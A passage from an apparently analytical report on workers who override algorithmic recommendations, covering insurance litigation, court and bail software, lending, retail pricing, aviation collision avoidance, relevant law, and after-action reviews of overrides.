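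UnitedHealth's records could settle much of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on evaluation, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care. The court denied the families' request for the disciplinary records of all NaviHealth employees. The documents must go back to November 2017. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so they may show whether managers treated staff differently after that.

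A victory for the families would still do little for case managers. The court dismissed most of the original claims in 2025. The remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke its promise to policyholders that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court isn't being asked whether employees may disagree with the software without being punished, except as evidence of who was really making the decisions.

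A ruling is not close either. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no judgment, settlement or decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to request permission to do so and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may well slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) later gave the families more time for expert evidence in its *Scheduling Order* and told both sides to propose new deadlines.

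The case is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. Patients are more likely to challenge a denial that looks wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often the software errs. The complaint's claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. For Medicare Advantage, Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. This suggests that many denials were wrong, but it can't show whether a case manager who wanted to extend a particular stay was right.

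### Explaining a disagreement to the court's leaders

Chinese courts enforce agreement more by requiring explanations than by setting targets. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen cites a 2022 report in which the information centre of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, said its system now reached the desk of every working judge. The software suggests relevant laws, drafts documents and alters what it identifies as human errors in a verdict. A judge who rejects its suggestion must explain why in writing, for the record.

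*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, March 2026), which draws on fieldwork and court documents, reports that judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and that internal court authorities often decide what counts as similar. If a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the software raises an alert, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. One provincial high court called this a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

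New Jersey's rule on written reasons differs from the system Luo describes. In New Jersey, the prosecution and defence can read a judge's explanation, and a higher court can review it. In Luo's account, the explanation goes to the judge's superiors before the ruling, which gives them a chance to stop it. A judge who expects to need their support for a promotion might choose a different sentence before anyone rejects an explanation.

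Some alerts must be useful, because courts ought to treat like cases alike, and a judge about to impose twice the usual sentence should probably have to say why. But an alert measures distance from past decisions, so it is most likely to go off in unusual cases, where the judge's private information is most valuable. Luo doesn't report how often the alerts appear or how often judges change their drafts.

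Prosecutors in Shanghai use similar software, a system called "206" that recommends sentences from more than 50 facts about a case, including the suspect's work history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (January 2026), found that prosecutors struggled to depart from the recommended sentence once they had seen it, even when the facts of the case might justify doing so. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, which would affect even prosecutors who faced no penalty for departing from the recommendation. Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an opinion before they consult the AI. This would help with anchoring, but it wouldn't help a judge who has to defend that opinion to the court's president.

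Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the help of the AI system "206" and 65.6% of those they made without it. The system may have improved the recommendations. But it is also designed to assist judges, and two people who consult the same software will tend to agree whether or not it is right.

Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already stated that AI can't decide cases in place of judges, and that judges may choose whether to use its help. These are guidelines, however, and the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that China has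 no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

Zhang's statement and Luo's account can both be accurate. If they are, judges are responsible for every decision but have to ask superiors to accept one that departs from the pattern. Following the software officially gives them no protection, but it may give them some in practice, since Wu and Lin found that officials can use its complexity as an excuse to pass the blame when a sentence turns out to be wrong.

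### Being watched

An employer can discourage staff from overruling the machine without a target or a form if they believe that someone is counting their overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Software gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county investigates some of the highest-scoring reports by default, and a supervisor has to approve any exception.

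Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed these workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Some believed that managers were monitoring how often they overrode the software, and felt they shouldn't disagree with it too often. Besides this organisational pressure, workers were influenced by what they knew about a family that the software didn't. Many also thought the software was predicting the wrong thing, since they were trying to judge whether a child was in danger now.

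The study doesn't show how many decisions this pressure changed, because it relied on workers' accounts of their jobs and didn't vary the monitoring. But the pressure probably leads screeners to accept some recommendations they think are wrong. If a screener believes managers will tolerate disagreement in one case out of ten, then in a month when the software seems wrong in two out of ten, the screener has to accept half of the recommendations that seem wrong. A sensible screener would save overrides for the cases with the strongest reasons, so giving up the first few would do little harm. Giving up more would mean following recommendations the screener was fairly sure were wrong.

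A manager can learn very little from the override rate alone. A screener who overrides often may be careless, or may handle the neighbourhoods where the county's records are least complete. Managers still need to collect overrides, because a cluster of them is often the first sign of a software fault. They could sort the overrides by type of case without ranking the people who made them.

### Counting how often people use AI

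Since 2025, several companies have begun to reward staff simply for using AI. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in April 2025 that the online-shopping company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Later that year, Meta told staff that from 2026 it would assess what they achieved with AI. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was linking promotion to senior roles with regular use of its AI tools, and tracking how often some senior staff logged in.

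Employees can meet a quota for using an AI tool without following its recommendations. An analyst who asks for a recommendation every morning and rejects every one would still satisfy a quota based on log-ins. Such a quota may also help employees who worry, like the freelancers in Almog's experiment, that relying on AI makes them look less able, because colleagues can't fault them for doing what the company requires.

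Whether a quota for AI use discourages disagreement depends on what the company counts. If it counts log-ins, staff can disagree freely, though some will open the tool and ignore it. If it counts accepted suggestions or the share of code written by AI, every rejection lowers the score, so the quota is in effect a target for agreeing with the AI. A quota of finished cases can also push people to agree, because it leaves them less time to check the AI's answers.

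### Changing the inputs

People who can't reject a recommendation can sometimes get a different one by changing the information it is based on. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl found this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), a study of consumer lending at a large European bank. To take personal judgement out of lending, the bank approved or rejected applicants using a score calculated from facts such as income. But the loan officers entered those facts, and the bank paid them according to how much they lent.

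When an application scored below the cut-off, officers often changed the entries and ran it again. Suppose the bank requires 50 points and an applicant gets 48. The officer enters a higher income, the score rises to 51, and the software recommends approval. The officer has overruled the original recommendation, but the final record shows a decision that matches the software's recommendation.

The extra attempts were concentrated among applications close to the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the attempts moved with it. This counts against the innocent explanation that officers were correcting typing errors or adding income that the applicant had forgotten to mention. Loans that had needed more attempts were also more likely to default, which wouldn't happen if the changes had only made the information more accurate.

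These officers wanted a bonus, but their method would work just as well for someone trying to avoid punishment. NaviHealth's case managers answered the questions that produced each estimate, such as how much help a patient needed to reach the toilet. A case manager who feared missing the 1% target could describe a patient as slightly more disabled than they were, get a longer estimate, and then keep to it.

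An employer that punishes open overrides may therefore get hidden ones, which are worse in most respects. A higher court could review the override in the Mercedes case because the judge had explained it openly, but nobody can review a correction that looks like data entry. False entries also end up in the records that developers use to improve the software. An adherence rate close to 100% may mean only that people have learned how to get the answer they want.

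### What the law requires

Most laws on automated decisions protect the person the decision is about. They typically require a human to take part, but do much less to limit what an employer may do to that human afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dealing with the problem. Article 14 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and the courts, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output. It also expects those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

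An employer that disciplines a loan officer for well-founded overrides has arguably not given that officer the authority the EU's AI Act requires, and a regulator could fine it for that. But the Act doesn't entitle the officer to compensation or reinstatement. It does extend the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which would cover an officer who complained to a regulator about an adherence quota but probably not one who just rejected a recommendation. The rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to give staff this authority, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them.

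Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. According to guidance from European regulators, a company can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer; the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

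In 2023 the EU's highest court made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used in deciding whether to lend. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose staff almost never depart from a score will struggle to argue that they make the decisions, so it has a reason to tolerate some overrides. Any benefit to staff is incidental. The right belongs to the applicant, so an officer whom the bank punished for an override couldn't rely on it.

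American rules on health insurance follow the same pattern. Medicare's regulators told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but can't end payment because of that prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. A California law in force since 2025, SB 1120, reserves decisions about medical necessity for doctors and other licensed professionals. The federal government proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI in December 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

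NaviHealth shows that such a requirement may achieve little. UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every decision to deny care. If so, a human professional is involved, as the rules require. But the 1% target applied to the case managers below them, who chose which patients to argue for. If a case manager was too worried to request an extension, the medical director could not approve it.

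California's SB 947, signed in September 2026 and effective from July 2027, limits how far employers can rely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. It could help a claims reviewer in one situation, where software flags the reviewer for too many overrides and the company dismisses them on that basis. The reviewer would then be the subject of an automated decision as well as a supervisor of one. Even then, a manager who looked into the matter and concluded that the reviewer disagreed too often could probably still dismiss them, because the law regulates how employers reach such decisions and doesn't make overriding software a protected act.

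An older California law does more for some doctors, although it was written without AI in mind. Section 2056 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes it unlawful to dismiss or penalise a physician principally for advocating medically appropriate care, which includes protesting against a policy that the physician reasonably believes prevents such care. It could therefore protect a doctor who refused to follow software that recommended sending a sick patient home. Like the protection the neutral employer would give, it depends on the doctor's reasons rather than the result. But the law covers physicians in California, so it would not have covered Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia.

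The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that called for some form of it. The evidence suggests that people fail to spot the algorithm's errors, and that their own changes often don't improve its decisions. Green also argues that oversight rules make it easier for officials to adopt flawed software, because they can say that a person has the final word, and easier to blame that person when the software fails.

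Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and evidence.

Reviewers' incentives strengthen Green's argument. A policy may give a reviewer training, time and an override button, and still achieve nothing if the reviewer's bonus falls with each override. An agency that had to test its oversight in advance would need to do so under the pay and performance-review system its staff work in. But Green's doubts about human judgement also weaken the case for a blanket right to override. If most people's overrides make decisions worse, as Angelova and co-authors found for most of the judges they studied, a law protecting every override would protect many mistakes.

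### Who should pay when the advice is wrong

Courts can also influence overrides through liability, the duty to compensate people who suffer harm. Mock-jury studies suggest that rejecting an AI's advice can increase a doctor's legal risk. Economists ask how the cost of compensation should be split between the person who used the software and the company that made it.

Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana (2025) modelled who should pay when a user's mistake harms someone else. In their model, a manufacturer chooses an AI's accuracy and price, and a user chooses whether to buy it and how much effort to put into understanding the decision. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes the user pay for all the harm. If they overestimate it, the manufacturer should sometimes pay part.

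Suppose the software gives bad advice in 10% of cases, each mistake causes $1,000 of harm, and the user pays for all of it. A user who knows this expects to lose $100 per case and will pay that much less for the software. If the manufacturer halves the error rate, the expected loss falls to $50, and the manufacturer can charge $50 more per case. It therefore has good reason to improve the software even though it pays no damages.

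Now suppose the user believes the error rate is 2% whatever the manufacturer does. The user won't pay extra for the improvement, so the manufacturer has no reason to make it. If the law makes the manufacturer pay half the damages, halving the error rate saves it $25 per case.

New EU product-liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and hold its maker liable for defects even without proof that it was careless. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, so they could help a patient injured by faulty software but not someone wrongly refused a loan.

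Shifting liability to the manufacturer also generally gives the user less reason to check the advice, because the user pays for less of the harm. If the manufacturer pays half of the damages whether the user followed the advice or rejected it, the rule doesn't favour either choice. But a manufacturer has an obvious argument that it shouldn't pay when the user ignored its product. If courts accept that argument, a user who follows bad advice pays for half of the harm, and a user who wrongly rejects good advice pays for all of it. If both mistakes cause equal harm, the user would then follow the software unless they were more than two-thirds sure that it was wrong.

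## How often are overrides right?

Protecting people who overrule an algorithm helps only if their decisions are often better than the recommendations they reject. Researchers have measured this for judges, hiring managers, shop managers and sales forecasters. On average, overrides usually made results worse, but some people and some kinds of override improved on the algorithm.

### Sixty-two bail judges

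Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of these cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge may overrule an algorithm just because she is more lenient than the officials who set its cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores, and asked which group would include fewer people who missed court or were arrested again. The judge had jailed some of the people the rule would have released, so the researchers estimated those people's misconduct from the records of more lenient judges. This is reasonable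 because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. Three alternative calculations put the 90% figure between 87% and 92%. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%.

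These judges had little chance to learn anything the software had missed. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. The judge in the Mercedes case had weighed the evidence in the shooting and noticed a misleading input. Judges who examine a case that closely may well be right more often when they overrule the software.

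### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the top tenth, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm with all the others. Judging by the paper's averages, the others handled about a fifth of the cases. Their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the first group's was 3.5 points higher.

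Stronger and weaker judges overruled the algorithm equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not consider. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge is a strong predictor.

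Weaker judges also demanded money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. Better judges more often used supervision and conditions aimed at drug and alcohol problems. Part of their success may therefore come from the conditions they imposed rather than from choosing the right people to release.

The groups also reacted differently to shocking cases. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while better judges' rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event. Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, since such a case reminds judges what a failed release looks like.

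A judge's experience, politics and legal training did not predict which group they belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group. Past results were a better predictor. Judges who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did, on average, 0.69 points worse than it in the second half. A court could use such records to give some judges more freedom than others, but it would misclassify many of them.

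### A trial that favoured the judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. In the interim results, which cover 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75%, but did not make the decisions detectably more accurate.

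The researchers also estimated that following every PSA recommendation would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, mainly because the court would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed the effect of the algorithm's cut-off, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the recommendation as it stood. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and judges who hadn't seen its recommendation required cash bail in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, the comparison almost automatically favours the more lenient side. A tool that recommends cash bail for 36% of people must be wrong about violent crime at least 31% of the time, while a court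 that never required cash bail would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

The result therefore depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. For violent crime, the judge does better than the PSA if a needless demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. In the earlier bail example, a failed release was three times as bad as a needless detention, a ratio of 0.33. At that ratio, the trial doesn't show which was better. But it also didn't show that the PSA alone was better at any ratio the researchers tried.

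An override can be right even if the judge predicts defendants' behaviour no better than the tool does. The tool may rank defendants well, but the officials who turned its scores into recommendations may have set the cutoff too high or too low.

### Hiring against a test

Hiring managers' overrides are easier to check, because an employer can see how long each new worker stays. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant was not hired.

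Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6–7% shorter stays. Short stays are expensive for the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

These managers' green applicants do not seem to have been unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who started work in a later month. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed 4% longer, which could be chance. Managers also do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. In the firms that recorded output, those who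 made more exceptions did not hire faster workers.

The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the researchers would have counted an exception that the manager never chose to make. The pattern remained when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely.

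Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error. Some may also have wanted to look indispensable, like the workers in Weitzner's model. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. The jobs were also simple, which limited what an interview could reveal. Managers hiring for more complex jobs may have more to add to a test's recommendation.

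### Zara's clearance sales

At the end of each season, the fashion retailer Zara cuts prices for about 10 to 12 weeks to clear its stock. In 2008 it tested software that recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries.

In the winter sales of 2010, Zara's country managers followed 61% of the software's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and managers who ran franchises followed only 46%. Zara had expected managers to follow the software willingly because it paid them in proportion to the revenue they generated. When they deviated, they mostly cut prices further than the software recommended, often reducing a price it had recommended leaving alone.

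The managers were still using their old rule, which was to cut a price if the stock would otherwise not sell out by the end of the sales. This can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop is marking down 100 shirts. At €20 it would sell 70 and take €1,400. At €12 it would sell all 100 and take €1,200. The higher price brings in more money but leaves 30 unsold shirts on the shelves for everyone to see. The managers' weekly reports also emphasised stock and speed of sales. For each extra week that a product would take to sell out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to deviate from the recommendation.

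Zara changed what managers saw on screen but left them as free as before to override the recommendations. In summer 2011, it began showing them clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. In the shirt example, this measure is 47% at €20 and 40% at €12. Displaying it had no detectable effect on adherence. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year for the same type of product. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to other managers'.

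Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think that managers couldn't interpret the percentage until they had something to compare it with. This is plausible, but Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had adhered least, and fell by 5 among those who had adhered most. Some of that would happen without new information, because people with extreme results in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

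The pilot also tested the software as a whole, not individual overrides. According to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), managers who deviated more often earned less revenue, but not every deviation was necessarily a mistake. Managers' overrides may be more useful where the software has little history to learn from. At a car-parts retailer, merchants who overruled the software reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it on products whose sales were still growing.

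### Large changes and small ones

Companies that forecast demand for their products often let planners adjust the software's forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners who make a large change probably know something specific, such as that a big customer is about to place an order. Planners who make a small change, such as from 1,000 units to 1,030, may have little reason for it.

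Upward adjustments were also much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast. They were more often in the wrong direction, meaning that demand fell short of the software's forecast. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes these companies' use of adjustments as excessive. A small burden on every override could help here. A planner who had to write a two-sentence explanation would probably stop making 3% changes but would still report the big order. A penalty that grew with the size of the adjustment would instead discourage the changes most likely to help.

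### Advice that exaggerates

Recommendations can also be wrong by design, even if the adviser and the person advised want the same thing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that bought price recommendations from a specialist company. Both sides wanted the hotels to earn more, but only the managers had to spend time on price changes, so the company wanted more frequent changes than they did. The software updated its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every five weeks.

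The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends. Suppose a room costs €100 and the best price is €110. A busy manager might ignore a recommendation of €110 but act on one of €112. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as they should have been, as in this example. The estimates for individual hotels ranged from 1.05 to 1.5.

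When managers changed a price, they copied the exaggerated recommendation about 84% of the time. When they set their own price, they made only about 72% of the recommended change. In the example, they would raise the price to about €108.70, which is closer to the best price than the recommended €112. This override would count as a failure under an adherence target.

Garcia and colleagues did not have access to the pricing algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from a model of how managers responded. Managers who simply distrusted software might respond similarly. The same model implies that the hotels would still do better to let the software set prices automatically. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the losses from bad pricing by only 1–2%, while full automation would reduce them by 4–36%. Most of the gain would come from more frequent price changes.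 Automation would also remove the reason to exaggerate recommendations, because they would take effect without a manager's attention.

### When pilots should obey

In a few situations, people should almost always follow the machine. One example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. When two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

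On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

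The controller's instruction would have worked if the other aircraft had stayed level or climbed. But the controller did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received, and the DHL pilots were relying on the Russian jet to climb. An override that looks sensible to one crew can therefore be fatal, because the other crew assumes that nobody will override the system. The pilots also had only seconds to decide, and were unlikely to have any useful information that the system lacked.

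German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew was not simply reckless. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may still refuse a TCAS instruction that would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall.

Bail and pricing decisions seldom have these features. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation doesn't make it dangerous for another judge to follow the recommendation in another case, and can usually take a few more minutes to decide.

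### What stronger machines change

Most of the tools in these studies are simple or old. The bail scores add up points, and Zara tested its software in 2008. There is much less evidence on how experts fare when they overrule the best models of 2026. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama3, on the Wisconsin cases and found that it also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. But Llama3 is far weaker than current models, and the researchers gave it only the facts that the PSA uses.

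A better machine makes it less likely that a person who disagrees with it is right. Suppose a person deciding alone is right 85% of the time, and that the person and the machine make their mistakes independently:

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Share in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 325 | 65% |
| **85%** | 255 | 50% |
| **95%** | 185 | 23% |
| **99%** | 157 | 5% |

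When the machine's errors fall from 250 per thousand to 10, the number of disagreements only halves. Someone who kept overruling the machine as confidently as before would go from being mostly right to nearly always wrong. Letting that person overrule the software could therefore improve decisions with an early version but do harm a few upgrades later, even though their judgement hadn't changed.

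However, the calculation treats every disagreement alike. Suppose four of the 99% machine's ten errors occur because it lacked an important fact. A person who overruled it only when they knew such a fact would make very few overrides, and most would be right. Better software working from the same information couldn't remove those errors.

Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated bail algorithm that used the same facts as the original and reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The better group of judges had beaten the original algorithm by 1.5 points, so on average they would probably still beat the new one by about one point.

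Current models may reduce that advantage in another way, because they can process far more than nine facts about a defendant. A model with the whole file in the Mercedes case might have detected the misleading "pending charge" and the weak identification evidence. The judge would then have had less private information to add, mostly things nobody had written down.

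## Can an after-action review tell a sound override from a lucky one?

Angelova and her co-authors needed nearly 38,000 bail cases to separate judges who overruled the algorithm well from judges who did so badly. A supervisor usually has a single override to judge and already knows its result, which can't show whether the person who made it was skilful or lucky. Many organisations would discuss the override in an after-action review, which can establish whether the person had good reasons for it. But most organisations hold these reviews after something has gone wrong.

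### Four questions and who answers them

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to get more out of training exercises. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) traces the idea to the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who interviewed soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War and later conflicts. In early training exercises, umpires scored units on what they could see. Laser equipment introduced in the 1980s made it possible to count casualties, which gave soldiers and observers the same facts to discuss. By 1999, reviews were the Army's main way of giving feedback after unit exercises (Morrison and Meliza, *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*). The Army still relies on them, and *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (U.S. Army, 2025) announces a new manual on how to run them.

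*The Leader’s Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (U.S. Army, 2013) divides a review into four parts, which could apply to an override as follows:

| The Army's four parts | Applied to an override |
|---|---|
| **What was supposed to happen** | What the decision was meant to achieve, and what the software recommended |
| **What happened** | What the person knew and did, and what followed |
| **What was right or wrong with it** | Whether the person's reasons justified departing from the recommendation |
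| **What to do differently next time** | Whether the person, the software or the procedure should change |

Reviewers who assume that the plan was to follow the software will treat an override as a mistake before anyone has discussed it. Under the Army's guide, reviewers judge actions by the commander's intent. For a bail judge, the equivalent would be ensuring that defendants come to court and commit no new crimes, without detaining anyone needlessly, and an override can serve that purpose.

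In a squad or platoon, everyone attends the review and is expected to speak. The leader asks open-ended questions and avoids giving a critique, because a critique offers only one point of view. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes.

In practice, review leaders often talk too much. Salter and Klein observed 40 reviews at an Army training centre and found that even many of the most proficient facilitators ended up lecturing. They cite an earlier analysis in which only 25% of reviews had high participation from the unit. Another study counted 1,959 comments and 354 questions in six recorded reviews, and found that soldiers took part most where the leader asked the most questions. The person who overruled the software may be the only one who knows what it missed, and a manager who spends the meeting explaining the software's recommendation won't find out.

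The training centre's handbook advised facilitators to spend a quarter of the time on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it. A review of an override probably needs more time on why the person did it, since their reasons are the main evidence of whether the decision was sound.

### What reviews achieve

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples, covering 2,136 individuals and teams, in a 2013 meta-analysis. Those who held reviews outperformed comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 75th percentile. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but their percentages match a change in percentile rank, not in output. Without three studies that had unusually large effects, the gain is 0.54 standard deviations, or about 21 percentile points.

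The reviews averaged 18 minutes. Those with a facilitator were about three times as effective as those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Only six samples came from real work, and the rest came from simulations.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found a somewhat larger average effect of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies. An appraisal by ACU, an Australian university, rates this meta-analysis as fairly low quality because it did not analyse how much the results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias had mixed results.

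The reviews in these studies may have been more candid than those in many workplaces, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only reviews held for learning and excluded performance appraisals. They note that people who expect punishment become more defensive and share less. IACP's *After Action Review*, a set of ground rules from an association of police chiefs, keeps reviews out of personnel evaluations. An employer who uses reviews to decide promotions can't assume they will work as well.

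Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether people learn more when they review successes as well as failures. They studied 98 Israeli soldiers learning to navigate on foot from a memorised route. After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes with each soldier. In one company, the commanders asked only about failures. In the other, they also asked which decisions had led to success. The average scores over three exercises were:

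| What commanders asked about | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures only** | 54 | 66 | 71 |
| **Failures and successes** | 46 | 64 | 76 |

The company that also discussed successes improved by 30 points and the other by 17, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p about 0.05). The company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it still finished ahead. The army would not let the researchers assign soldiers individually, so some other difference between the companies could explain part of the gap.

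Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest why discussing successes might help. At first, soldiers gave about seven causes for a failure but four for a success. After a week, those whose commanders asked about successes gave about seven causes for a success too, while the others still gave four. Ellis and Davidi point out that people who examine a success may discover that it was an accident. Someone whose override succeeded by luck is unlikely to discover this unless somebody asks them why it worked.

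Navigation has clear right answers, however, because a soldier either reaches a point on the route or doesn't. It is often much harder to tell whether an override was right.

### Reviews that start with a failure

Suppose a buyer for a chain of shops overrules the stock-ordering software ten times in a year. Six of these overrides each prevent a €10,000 loss and the other four each cause one, so the buyer saves the company €20,000 overall. But if managers review overrides only after a loss, they will examine only the four that failed, which cost €40,000 in total.

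A second buyer overrules the software five times, averting one loss and causing four, at a net cost of €30,000. The managers will again examine four failures that cost €40,000, so they cannot tell which buyer helped the company and which harmed it.

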